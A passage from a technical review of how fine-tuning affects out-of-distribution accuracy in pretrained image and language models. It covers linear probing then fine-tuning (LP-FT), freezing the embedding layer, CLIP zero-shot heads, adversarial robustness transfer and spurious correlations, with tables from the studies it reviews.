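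Freezing the embedding layer and training everything else with SGD closed the gap. CLIP ViT-L/14 improved most, from 66.8% to 83.0%. (The paper's text reports this gain as 14.3 points, but the accuracies in its table differ by 16.2.) Freezing the same layer under AdamW raised the average accuracy over all networks only from 76.0% to 76.5%. Such a small gain would be expected if AdamW and freezing both help by keeping the embedding layer close to its pretrained state.

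The size of AdamW's lead over plain SGD is uncertain. For the CLIP ViT-B/16, three runs with SGD on DomainNet gave an OOD accuracy of 72.8%, with a 90% confidence interval of ±18 points, compared with ±1.1 points for AdamW. Accuracy with SGD therefore varied widely between runs, and DomainNet alone accounts for two-fifths of AdamW's average lead on that network. Freezing the embedding layer helped on ID data as well as OOD data. When the CLIP ViT-L/14 was fine-tuned on sketches, freezing that layer raised accuracy from 84.3% to 97.1% on new sketches and from 60.8% to 93.1% on photographs.

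Large first-layer gradients seem to come from a mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning. Kumar, Shen and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet design once with SGD and once with AdamW. Only the AdamW version had an unusually large first-layer gradient, and only that version lost OOD accuracy when fine-tuned with SGD. Both versions received a random head for the new task, so the head cannot explain the difference.

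The pattern has exceptions. The ViT pretrained with labels also had a large first-layer gradient, yet SGD and AdamW did about equally well on it. On Living-17, SGD usually did better than AdamW for networks pretrained on ImageNet pictures. Living-17 consists of ImageNet pictures too, so training on images so similar to the pretraining data may have done little harm to the embedding layer.

CLIP networks had the largest gaps in the original experiments, and Kumar, Shen and colleagues suggest that an overtrained first layer may explain why they were so easy to damage. But their seven networks do not include the CLIP ResNet-50 that had the 24-point gap on DomainNet, so it is only a guess that this caused that gap.

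### Freezing the first layer or replacing the random head

Freezing the embedding layer leaves the random head in place, while LP-FT replaces it but still lets the embedding layer change. Kumar, Shen and colleagues tested the two methods separately and together on the CLIP ViT-B/16. The table shows average accuracy over the five datasets, with ID accuracy in brackets.

| Fine-tuning method | From a random head | From a probed head (LP-FT) |
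|---|---|---|
| SGD | 67.9 (90.0) | 75.0 (91.2) |
| AdamW | 76.0 (92.1) | 75.7 (92.2) |
| SGD, first layer frozen | 75.9 (92.1) | 77.5 (92.1) |

Linear probing alone scored 71.5% on OOD data and 86.4% on ID data.

With SGD, freezing the first layer gained 8.0 points and probing first (LP-FT) gained 7.1. Doing both gained 9.6 points, not the roughly 15 expected if they fixed separate problems, so their benefits mostly overlap. As in the original experiments, LP-FT also used a learning rate ten times lower, which protects the embedding layer regardless of the head.

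With AdamW, the probed head made no difference on average. It raised OOD accuracy by 1.7 points on Living-17 and 0.9 on DomainNet, but lowered it by 1.0 on FMoW and 3.7 on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds results are not quite comparable, because Kumar, Shen and colleagues used the last checkpoint for LP-FT on that dataset instead of choosing one by ID accuracy.

These results are evidence that a random head alone does not cause the loss. A network with a random head did as well when fine-tuned with AdamW, or with its first layer frozen, as it did when probed first and then fine-tuned with AdamW. The results fit the broader idea that fine-tuning harms OOD accuracy by damaging useful pretrained layers. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, the abstract of a 2022 workshop talk, describes the problem in these broad terms and lists linear probes and embedding layers among the parts that can be tuned selectively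 to preserve pretrained information. But the proof concerns a narrower point, the difference between the directions that training changes and those it leaves alone. Kumar, Shen and colleagues did not compare how far the features of ID and OOD images moved, so their experiments do not test that part of the claim.

The two accounts can both be true. The embedding layer's gradient passes back through the head, so a random head may produce bad updates that do the most harm in the embedding layer. Probing would then help by shrinking the error signal, and freezing the embedding layer would help by preventing updates to that layer. Testing this would require measuring the embedding layer's gradient again after probing.

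The choice of optimizer also affects whether fine-tuning has lower OOD accuracy than linear probing, which is the most basic part of the claim. On a CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuning was 3.6 points less accurate than linear probing with SGD but 4.5 points more accurate with AdamW. With AdamW, fine-tuning led by about 11 points on both Waterbirds and FMoW, by 3 on Camelyon and by 0.1 on DomainNet, and trailed by 3.4 on Living-17.

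Some of these reversals are consistent with the theory, which predicts an advantage for probing only when the features are good. Probing scored only 47.2% on ID satellite images, against 70.1% for fine-tuning with AdamW, so CLIP's features were evidently poor for that task. The DomainNet result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Fine-tuning with AdamW matched the probe there, even though sketches differ a great deal from photographs and CLIP's features seem excellent for the task. A probe on them classified 94.5% of new sketches and 89.1% of photographs correctly.

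### Starting from a zero-shot head

Vision-language models such as CLIP allow a cleaner test of how the starting head affects OOD accuracy, because fine-tuning can begin with a zero-shot head instead of a random one. If a random head causes the loss of OOD accuracy, starting with a zero-shot head should largely avoid that loss.

Alec Radford and colleagues, who built CLIP, reported in 2021 that fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the training source and lowered it on shifted data. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, confirmed the loss on shifted data when fine-tuning began with a zero-shot head. They trained three sizes of CLIP vision transformer on photographs from DomainNet and tested them on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. They also trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. They compared zero-shot, all-zero and probed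 heads, and also tested a linear probe and the zero-shot model without further training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four shifted test sets.

| Training data and network | Zero-shot model, no training | Linear probing | Fine-tuning from a zero head | LP-FT | Fine-tuning from a zero-shot head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, ViT-B/32 | 52.4 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 41.4 | 49.8 |
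| DomainNet, ViT-B/16 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 46.0 | 54.7 |
| DomainNet, ViT-L/14 | 66.3 | 55.9 | 62.5 | 54.8 | 63.6 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 45.6 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 59.3 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 53.3 | 57.1 |
| ImageNet, ViT-L/14 | 71.8 | 67.4 | 68.2 | 64.5 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning from the zero-shot head lowered average out-of-distribution accuracy by 2 to 4 points compared with the untrained zero-shot model, but the ViT-B/16 gained 6 points on new DomainNet photographs and nearly 15 on ImageNet. Higher learning rates and longer training made both the losses and the gains larger. The effect varied by dataset. Fine-tuning the ViT-B/16 raised accuracy from 62.1% to 72.6% on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles the training data, but lowered it from 52.1% to 39.2% on ImageNet-A.

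Fine-tuning therefore lowers OOD accuracy even when the head is not randomly initialized. This does not contradict the linear proof, because Proposition 3.7 guarantees no drop in OOD accuracy only when the pretrained features are perfect and the initial head has no training error. The zero-shot ViT-B/16 misclassifies about a third of ImageNet's validation images, so fine-tuning starts with many errors, and their gradients change the lower layers.

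Starting from a zero-shot head beat starting from a zero head in all six pairings, by 0.4 to 2.5 points, and the advantage shrank as the network grew. This is consistent with one part of the claim, that a better starting head reduces the loss, although the effect is small.

LP-FT, however, came last in all six pairings, behind even the linear probe it started from. The learning rate is probably one reason. Nam and colleagues used 0.00001 for every starting head, which could be too high for a probed head even if it suits a zero head. Kumar and colleagues had fine-tuned at lower rates after probing.

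A more serious problem is that the linear probe was less accurate than the zero-shot model on OOD data, although both use the same frozen features. The probe was about 10 points less accurate on the DomainNet shifts and 4 to 5 points less accurate on the ImageNet shifts. It was more accurate on data from the training source, by 10 points for the ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Because the features did not change, feature distortion cannot be the cause. Fitting the head to ID labels was enough to lower OOD accuracy, and LP-FT starts fine-tuning after that loss. Kumar and colleagues did not make this comparison in their average results, which compared a probed head with a random one.

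The results also differ from those of the 2022 experiments on the same network. Both groups trained a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-R. In 2022, fine-tuning was 18 points less accurate than probing, and LP-FT was the most accurate. Nam and colleagues found 64.2% for fine-tuning from a zero head, 63.2% for probing and 62.2% for LP-FT. Fine-tuning did 12 points better in the later study and probing 7 points worse, which reversed the order. Across all four ImageNet shifts and three network sizes, fine-tuning from either a zero or a zero-shot head had a higher average accuracy than probing, although probing was more accurate on ImageNet-A.

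The two groups used different learning rates, training lengths and methods of setting the initial head, and the published figures do not isolate the cause of the gap in their results. But a gap this large between two careful studies of the same network means that the ranking of fine-tuning and probing on OOD data depends partly on the training setup, and cannot be reliably predicted from the network and the shift alone.

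### How far CLIP's features move

Kumar and colleagues had measured how far each image's features move during fine-tuning and offered the result as direct evidence for distortion. Nam and colleagues also repeated this measurement, for all three network sizes, four learning rates and four lengths of training.

On ImageNet, the features of ID and shifted images moved about equally far. On DomainNet, the features of the paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches moved further than those of the photographs, the opposite of what the plain-language version of the theory predicts. Nam and colleagues conclude that the result contradicts the theory, and they blame its assumptions that the network is linear with more weights than it needs and that the shifted data is perpendicular to the training data.

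The results weaken the claim that uneven movement causes the loss, but perhaps less than that conclusion suggests. As with the original measurements, OOD features can move as far as ID features without contradicting the linear theorem, and the distance a feature moves does not show its direction.

Still, the original paper had presented larger ID movement as confirmation, and it had found this on DomainNet too, when training on sketches instead of photographs. Because the prediction holds for training on sketches but fails for training on photographs, it is weak evidence for the mechanism.

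Nam and colleagues ran the same check on LP-FT. LP-FT reduced feature movement considerably, as Kumar and colleagues had found, but had the lowest OOD accuracy of the three fine-tuning methods. Reducing feature movement was therefore not enough to keep OOD accuracy high.

As an alternative to feature distortion, Nam and colleagues propose that fine-tuning weakens the connection between the vision and text halves of CLIP. CLIP scores an image x against a text t by the inner product of the image features g(x) and the text's vector. They call the negative of this score the energy, a term from physics-inspired models that assign low energy to likely combinations. They measured how much fine-tuning changed the energies by averaging the squared change over images and 10,000 texts of random tokens. Across a range of fine-tuning methods, including ones that average the pretrained and fine-tuned weights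 or penalize distance from the pretrained weights, those that changed the energies less kept more of their accuracy on shifted data.

Their own method, Lipsum-FT, adds this change to the training loss as a penalty. At each step it draws M random texts with vectors t₁, …, t_M and computes

R = (1/2M) Σₘ (tₘ · g(x) − tₘ · g₀(x))²,

where g₀ gives the pretrained features. For the ViT-B/16, the average over the four DomainNet shifts rose from 54.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 59.1%, and over the four ImageNet shifts from 57.1% to 62.7%. Both figures exceed those of the untrained zero-shot model, and ID accuracy rose slightly as well.

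The penalty is more closely related to feature distortion than Nam and colleagues suggest. Each bracket equals tₘ · (g(x) − g₀(x)), the change in the features along the direction of one text. Lipsum-FT therefore penalizes feature change only in directions where the text encoder can place a text. Its success supports the idea that fine-tuning loses OOD accuracy by changing features, and suggests that some changes matter more than others. The method does not use any difference between how ID and OOD features move, since it uses only the training images.

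### Robustness to deliberate attacks

A network can also lose its resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to make the network misclassify it. Some networks gain this resistance from pretraining on attacked images. If fine-tuning damages the pretrained features, it might destroy the resistance even when accuracy on ordinary images goes up.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, first worked out how much resistance a linear head can inherit. Let a be an alteration within a fixed size limit. They proved that, with high probability,

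adversarial loss − ordinary loss ≤ H · C · (average over images x of max over a of ‖g(x + a) − g(x)‖) + a sampling term.

H measures the size of the head's weights, C limits how steeply the loss can change as the head's scores change, and the sampling term shrinks as the number of images grows. Nern and colleagues call the average in brackets the adversarial sensitivity score. Linear probing does not change the features, so an engineer can compute this score from unlabelled images before training the head. Fine-tuning does change them, so a score computed beforehand predicts little.

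A larger head loosens this bound, but this conflicts less than it seems to with Tomihari and Sato's finding that larger heads protect features during fine-tuning. A second theorem compares the feature change with the gap between the scores of two classes, divided by the distance between their weights. Multiplying the whole head by ten leaves that ratio unchanged, so a uniformly larger head increases the loss under attack without making any answer easier to change.

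Nern and colleagues then transferred two attack-resistant networks, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, to CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (landscapes and street scenes). The table gives percentage accuracy on attacked images, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets.

| Pretraining and new task | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
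| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 3.9 (94.2) | 42.2 (70.9) | 1.4 (93.9) |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 40.0 (95.1) | 56.2 (84.0) | 36.0 (95.0) |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 7.5 (90.1) | 56.8 (78.5) | 27.1 (89.2) |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 38.4 (98.6) | 15.8 (92.4) | 44.5 (98.5) |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 63.5 (95.7) | 0.0 (87.2) | 73.9 (95.6) |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 85.8 (93.9) | 85.3 (91.2) | 85.9 (93.9) |

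Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 network raised accuracy on ordinary images by up to 23 points but removed most of the resistance on two of the three tasks. LP-FT did little to prevent this loss. On CIFAR-10, the sensitivity score rose from 0.98 for the pretrained features to 8.93 after fine-tuning and 6.44 after LP-FT. The probe had classified only 70.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, leaving many errors for the second stage to correct by changing the features. This resembles the simulations of Boursier and Flammarion, in which LP-FT delayed damage when the task required something the pretrained features lacked.

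The ImageNet network shows why preserving pretrained features is not always desirable. Its features were already very sensitive to attacks on the small CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images, which Nern and colleagues had to enlarge to fit the network. A probe on those features remained vulnerable and classified none of the attacked Fashion-MNIST images correctly. Fine-tuning removed much of this weakness, and LP-FT removed more. In the theory, too, protecting pretrained features helps only when they are good for the new data.

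The experiments test whether a probed head preserves a useful property of the features. They don't measure OOD accuracy in the original paper's sense, because they compare ordinary and attacked images from the same source. LP-FT had a lower sensitivity score than plain fine-tuning in five of the six transfers, but higher accuracy under attack in only four, one of them by just 0.1 points.

### LP-FT as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

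Recent papers use LP-FT mainly as a baseline for new methods. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) studied resistance to accidental damage such as noise, blur and odd colours. They pretrained small image networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with 15 kinds of corruption, transferred them to a harder dataset using only clean images, and tested them on clean images and four unfamiliar kinds of corruption. Their method trains a separate network on the new task while pushing one of its layers to match the robust pretrained network's pattern of similarities between images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over MobileNetV2, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-169. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

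| Transfer | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | LP-FT | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 17.3 | 53.0 | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet | 7.7 | 21.2 | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet | 21.1 | 21.5 | 24.0 | 25.7 |

LP-FT beat fine-tuning only in the transfer from CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet, where it did so for all three designs. This was also the only transfer in which probing came close to fine-tuning. Features learned from ten categories did little to help distinguish a hundred or more, and starting from a head fitted to them was worse than starting from a new one. These results are consistent with the original condition that the features must suit the task. A probe takes little time to train, so engineers could use one as a rough check on whether LP-FT will help, but three transfers between small datasets are not enough to establish a rule. BIRD had the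 highest accuracy in all nine combinations of design and transfer.

In *FACT*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the distortion argument to small labelled sets. In active fine-tuning, a program chooses a few images from a large unlabelled collection, people label them, and the network trains only on those. Like Kumar and colleagues in their slides, Xu and colleagues reason that so few images span only a few directions, so fine-tuning will do badly even on new images from the same collection.

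FACT runs LP-FT, then freezes the fine-tuned network again and trains a small classifier on slightly altered copies of its features. The table shows some of the results for a small vision transformer, as percentage accuracy on the ordinary test sets. The task in Stanford Cars is to identify a car's make, model and year.

| Dataset and share of images labelled | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT | FACT |
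|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.1% (50 images) | 54.4 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2% | 90.1 | 90.5 | 93.4 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% (500 images) | 26.1 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 71.0 | 71.6 | 78.4 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet, 2% | 54.2 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| Stanford Cars, 5% | 6.8 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Stanford Cars, 30% | 51.9 | 23.6 | 48.9 | 57.3 |

With 50 labelled images from CIFAR-10, probing beat fine-tuning by 22 points, and with 1,000 the two were almost level. The theory predicts that the gap will narrow in this way as the training images span more of the space. Overfitting would also produce this pattern, because a network with 22 million weights can memorize 50 images in many ways, and Xu and colleagues cite overfitting as the reason for their third stage. They did not measure feature movement, so the experiments cannot separate the two explanations. They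 also trained plain fine-tuning for 300 epochs and the other methods for 50, which makes the comparison less even.

LP-FT did better than fine-tuning in 25 of 27 combinations of dataset and labelled share, including versions of CIFAR with unequal numbers of images per category. The two exceptions were Stanford Cars with 20% and 30% of the images labelled. Pretrained features don't separate similar models of car well, as the probe's 23.6% accuracy shows, and with enough labels, rebuilding them by fine-tuning from a random head worked better. These were all ID tests, so they didn't measure accuracy under the shifts that motivated LP-FT.

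FACT beat LP-FT in all 27 combinations. On CIFAR-100 with 500 labels, FACT's third stage raised accuracy from 37.5% to 61.1% without changing the features further, and almost all of the gain remained without the altered copies. LP-FT's features were thus much better than the accuracy of its predictions implied. The weak point was the head, which had started as a probe with 24.0% accuracy.

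## Misleading features that a linear probe picks up

A probed head can be a poor starting point even when it fits the training data perfectly. If most waterbirds in the training photographs appear over water, features that respond to water predict the label almost as well as features that respond to the bird, and a linear probe gives weight to both. A correlation that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere is called a spurious correlation. Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, even when a more reliable one is present, which is known as simplicity bias.

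A small example shows how LP-FT handles such a cue. Suppose the correct output is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the pretrained network has two features. The bird feature equals the correct output, and the background feature is +3 for water and −3 for land. In training, every bird appears over its usual background, so a linear head fits the data perfectly if its weights, a for the bird feature and b for the background feature, satisfy a + 3b = 1. Under squared error, gradient descent from zero reaches a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, because each weight grows in proportion to the size of its feature. For a waterbird over land, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the network classifies it as a landbird.

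The second stage of LP-FT cannot correct this head, because the training error is already zero and so no weight changes. Proposition 3.7 does not cover this example, because the two features always vary together in the training data.

### Photographs paired with digits

In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested LP-FT on images with a planted cue. Each image, which they call a domino, joins a CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. Every category has its own digit, such as 2 for "bird", but the photograph determines the label. The digit matched the photograph's category in 95%, 99% or 100% of the images, depending on the training set.

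The experiments adapted a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2 and tested it on out-of-distribution photographs from STL. One test set kept the matching digits, and another paired photographs with digits at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Matches in training | Test digits | FT | LP | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Matching | 98.1 | 91.6 | 97.9 |
| 95% | Random | 60.2 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
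| 99% | Matching | 99.3 | 93.9 | 94.8 |
| 99% | Random | 36.3 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| 100% | Matching | 97.9 | 95.1 | 95.9 |
| 100% | Random | 27.0 | 77.0 | 75.5 |

Plain fine-tuning depended heavily on the digits, but it still did better than training from scratch, which scored between 10.6% and 18.2% on random digits. Guessing would score 10%.

The linear probe also used the digits, although its features were frozen. The accuracy gap between the two test sets is a rough measure of this dependence. After training with 95% matches, the gap was 12 points for the probe, 14 for LP-FT and 38 for plain fine-tuning. LP-FT therefore relied on the digits about as much as the probe did, and its lead over the probe on random digits reflects higher overall accuracy. With 99% and 100% matches, LP-FT's fine-tuning stage lowered accuracy on random digits by 0.5 and 1.5 points, respectively.

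### Calibration, corruption and modified probes

Trivedi and colleagues also compared the three methods on tasks from the original experiments, using the same kinds of pretrained network. Besides accuracy, they measured each network's robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur, and its calibration error, which is the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The table gives both in per cent. A lower calibration error is better.

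| Task and measure | FT | LP | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, OOD accuracy | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images | 74.3 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10, OOD calibration error | 7.7 | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| Living-17, OOD accuracy | 71.7 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| Living-17, accuracy on corrupted images | 70.1 | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Living-17, OOD calibration error | 7.1 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| DomainNet, OOD accuracy | 45.2 | 80.1 | 79.9 |
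| DomainNet, accuracy on corrupted sketches | 51.9 | 60.2 | 63.4 |

LP-FT had the best average rank over all the measures, but it was not the best on each. On Living-17 it was the best calibrated of the three on ID images, with an error of 2.2 points, and the worst calibrated on OOD images. Someone who checked its confidence only on held-out training data would be misled. A large probed head, which Tomihari and Sato linked to overconfidence, could be one cause. (The table omits calibration on DomainNet because the paper's own tables disagree about those figures.)

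On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning beat LP-FT on all three measures, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found LP-FT about 5 points ahead on the average of the same two OOD test sets. Plain fine-tuning scored about the same in both studies, but LP-FT scored about 5 points lower in the later one. On DomainNet, LP-FT worked acceptably only with a learning rate of 0.0000003, a thousand times lower than for plain fine-tuning. At that rate, the network stays close to the probe and makes largely the same errors.

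Trivedi and colleagues therefore changed the probing step in three ways, intending each to make the head depend on more than one simple feature:

- Virtual adversarial training looks for the small change to each feature vector that most alters the predicted probabilities, and penalizes that alteration.
- Uncertainty-driven perturbation trains the head on feature vectors shifted so as to make its predictions as uncertain as possible.
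- A soup trains several sparse heads, each with few nonzero weights, and averages them.

On the dominoes, all three methods raised accuracy on random digits by at least 2 points over ordinary LP-FT. Accuracy was up to 4 points lower when the first two were applied during fine-tuning instead of probing. Trivedi and colleagues explain that if the probe already fits the data using simple features, little gradient reaches the complex ones.

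Gains on the real datasets were uneven. On CIFAR-10, the probe with virtual adversarial training raised LP-FT's OOD accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0% and its accuracy on corrupted images from 69.2% to 74.4%, about level with plain fine-tuning. On Living-17 and DomainNet, none of the probes changed OOD accuracy by more than a point. The features changed about as much as under ordinary LP-FT, so reduced distortion cannot explain the gains. It is less certain that the new heads used fewer misleading cues, because these datasets have no planted cue to check against.

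### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a misleading cue may still compute the reliable feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) examined this on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The training set has 3,498 and 1,057 images in the two groups where bird and background match, and only 184 and 56 in the two where they don't. Failures on the small groups barely lower average accuracy, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups.

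Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. A network trained without any mismatched images scored 38.4% on the normal test images and 94.0% on the grey ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, which is only slightly higher, so the other two had evidently learned or kept features of the birds.

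Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, reverses the order of LP-FT. It fine-tunes the whole network first, then discards the head, freezes the features, and fits a new head by logistic regression on held-out examples. These examples include equal numbers from each group, so the cue no longer predicts the label. A penalty pushes most of the head's weights to zero, and the final head is the average of ten fits to different balanced samples.

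The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on four datasets. Group DRO, a competing method, trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst, and requires group labels for all the training data.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Fine-tuned network | New head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
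| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of an identity group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Deep feature reweighting lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 on CivilComments, because the background or the mention of a group helps predict the label on most examples. Unlike LP-FT, it also needs a set of labelled examples in which the cue does not predict the label.

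A new head can read a feature accurately even if training didn't teach the network that feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on their own dominoes by training a network from random weights to tell 0 from 1. A new head on its features could distinguish other digits with 92.5% accuracy, coats from dresses with 92.1%, and cars from trucks with 61.4%, although the network had trained on none of these. When the cue was perfectly correlated with the label, networks trained on whole dominoes did about as well on the clothing and vehicle tasks as the network trained only on digits, so they had probably learned little about clothes or vehicles. They did better when the correlation was 95% or 99%.

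A linear head trained on balanced data reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA with plain ImageNet features. With fine-tuned features, the same kind of head reached 92.9% and 88.3%. Fine-tuning had made the reliable features easier for a linear head to use, even though the head trained during fine-tuning gave them poor weights.

### Why the new head works

Later work suggested that the balanced data might be unnecessary. Tyler LaBonte and colleagues found in 2023 that retraining the last layer on held-out data improved worst-group accuracy even when that data was as imbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025).

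They first suspected that retraining the head on held-out images helps because of neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point. That point would mostly reflect the large groups, and held-out images, which don't collapse, might give a fairer head. But the collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training. They found strong evidence for a simpler cause, which is that the groups were better balanced in the held-out sets than in the training sets. When the balance was the same, retraining did not improve on the original head. Two methods that don't use group labels balance the groups indirectly. One of them gives more weight to examples that the fine-tuned network gets wrong, which are often from the small groups.

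This supports Kirichenko and colleagues on the main point, that the features are usable, but it shows that a new head is not enough by itself. It also explains why LP-FT offers no special protection against misleading cues. The method fits its probe to the training set with the groups in their original proportions, so training still rewards the probe for using the background.

Another possibility is to edit the trained weights. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports results as good as or better than those of other methods after changing one weight of a trained network. Such a small edit would be unlikely to work if the network had lost the reliable feature.

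### When fine-tuning erodes the reliable feature

The reliable feature does not always survive. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, proved that in a two-layer linear network the outcome depends on noise. In their model, the reliable feature predicts the label with an error of variance η²_core, and the cue follows the label with an error of variance η²_spu. Both carry information about the label, so the lowest training loss comes from using both, with a share

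α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

of the weight on the reliable feature. If the cue is twice as noisy as the reliable feature, measured by standard deviation, α is 0.8. If the reliable feature is twice as noisy, α is 0.2.

A new head can rescale the learned features, but when a feature mixes the reliable signal with the cue, scaling up the signal also scales up the cue, which is now only noise. When the signal is less noisy than the cue, Ye and colleagues prove that the test loss after retraining approaches at most 1 + η²_core/η²_spu times the lowest possible loss, or 1.25 times in the first case above. When the signal is noisier than the cue, they prove a lower bound on the test loss that can be far above the lowest possible loss.

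They tested this by flipping labels. In Waterbirds the background disagrees with the label in 5% of training images, so the bird becomes the noisier guide once more than 5% of the labels are wrong. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with versions that froze some or all of the pretrained features, and in each case retrained the head on data where the background did not predict the bird. Their method, Freeze then Train, picks out the main directions of variation in the pretrained features without using labels, freezes those, and trains a second copy of the network to supply the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. (They defined the groups by background alone, so the figures are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues.)

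| Wrong labels | No features frozen | A quarter frozen | Half frozen | All frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 93.2 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 93.1 |

With clean labels, freezing everything lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, because fine-tuning had improved the features. With 10% wrong labels, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, though on CelebA it still helped by 0.5 points at that level of noise. On dominoes, the effect of fine-tuning ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. Freezing half the features worked well throughout on Waterbirds, but it also relies on retraining the head afterwards on suitable data.

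Fine-tuning can also leave a misleading cue in place. In a transformer, an attention head is a component of the feature extractor that selects which parts of the input to use. It is unrelated to the output head. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that one attention head in an ImageNet-pretrained network responded to annotations in the corners of 61.5% of chest X-rays before fine-tuning and 62.5% after. Of the 123 X-rays affected before fine-tuning, 121 were still affected afterward. The paper recommends training on images without annotations or penalizing the attention head during training.

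*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues similarly that gradient updates in language models cannot separate what makes a task learnable from what merely accompanies it. Its method prevents fine-tuning from creating new dependence on the accompanying factor but leaves the factor in the model, where it may have legitimate uses.

### How this fits feature distortion

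Retraining the head can improve accuracy even when feature distortion caused the error, because distortion also creates a mismatch between the head and the features. In the two-dimensional example, fine-tuning ends with feature weights (0.898, 0.8) and a head of 0.668, while the true weights are (0.6, 0.8). If the new inputs lie on the vertical axis, refitting the head to them gives 1, which makes the predictions correct. If the new inputs vary equally along both axes, the best head is 0.815, which reduces the mean squared error from 0.070 to 0.039. Retraining the head cannot remove the remaining error, because the head scales both feature weights equally and so cannot correct their ratio.

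"Distortion" therefore covers two kinds of damage, and a new head can repair only one of them. On Waterbirds with clean labels, a new head could repair all of the damage, and the fine-tuned features were better than the pretrained ones. When many labels were wrong, it could repair only part of the damage.

Uneven feature change can't be the only problem, because a linear probe can fail even on good features that stay frozen. On the dominoes, the probe lost between 12 and 18 points when the digits stopped matching, although the features hadn't changed. LP-FT can limit the damage done by changing the features, but it can't detect that a cue is misleading. An engineer who has labelled satellite images only from North America can't detect this from those images either, and would need at least some labelled images from elsewhere to fit a head that ignores the cue.

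## Tests on language models

Kumar and colleagues' explanation starts with a random head, but language models aren't always fine-tuned with one. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last layer, the output layer, turns the features into one score for every token in the vocabulary. To sort reviews into positive and negative, engineers usually replace this layer with a new head that has random weights. The theory then applies just as it does to an image classifier.

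Engineers who fine-tune a model to write text keep the output layer, because the task is still to choose the next token. Pretraining has already fitted that layer to the features, so any loss of accuracy on unfamiliar text cannot come from a random head. The features may still change, though. In the linear model, they are guaranteed to stay intact only if the starting head leaves no training error, and a pretrained model usually makes many errors on a new task. The closest parallel in images is CLIP with its zero-shot head, where Nam and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered OOD accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

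An engineer can classify reviews with a new output layer, or keep the old one and train the model to write "positive" or "negative" after each review.

### RoBERTa with and without a probed head

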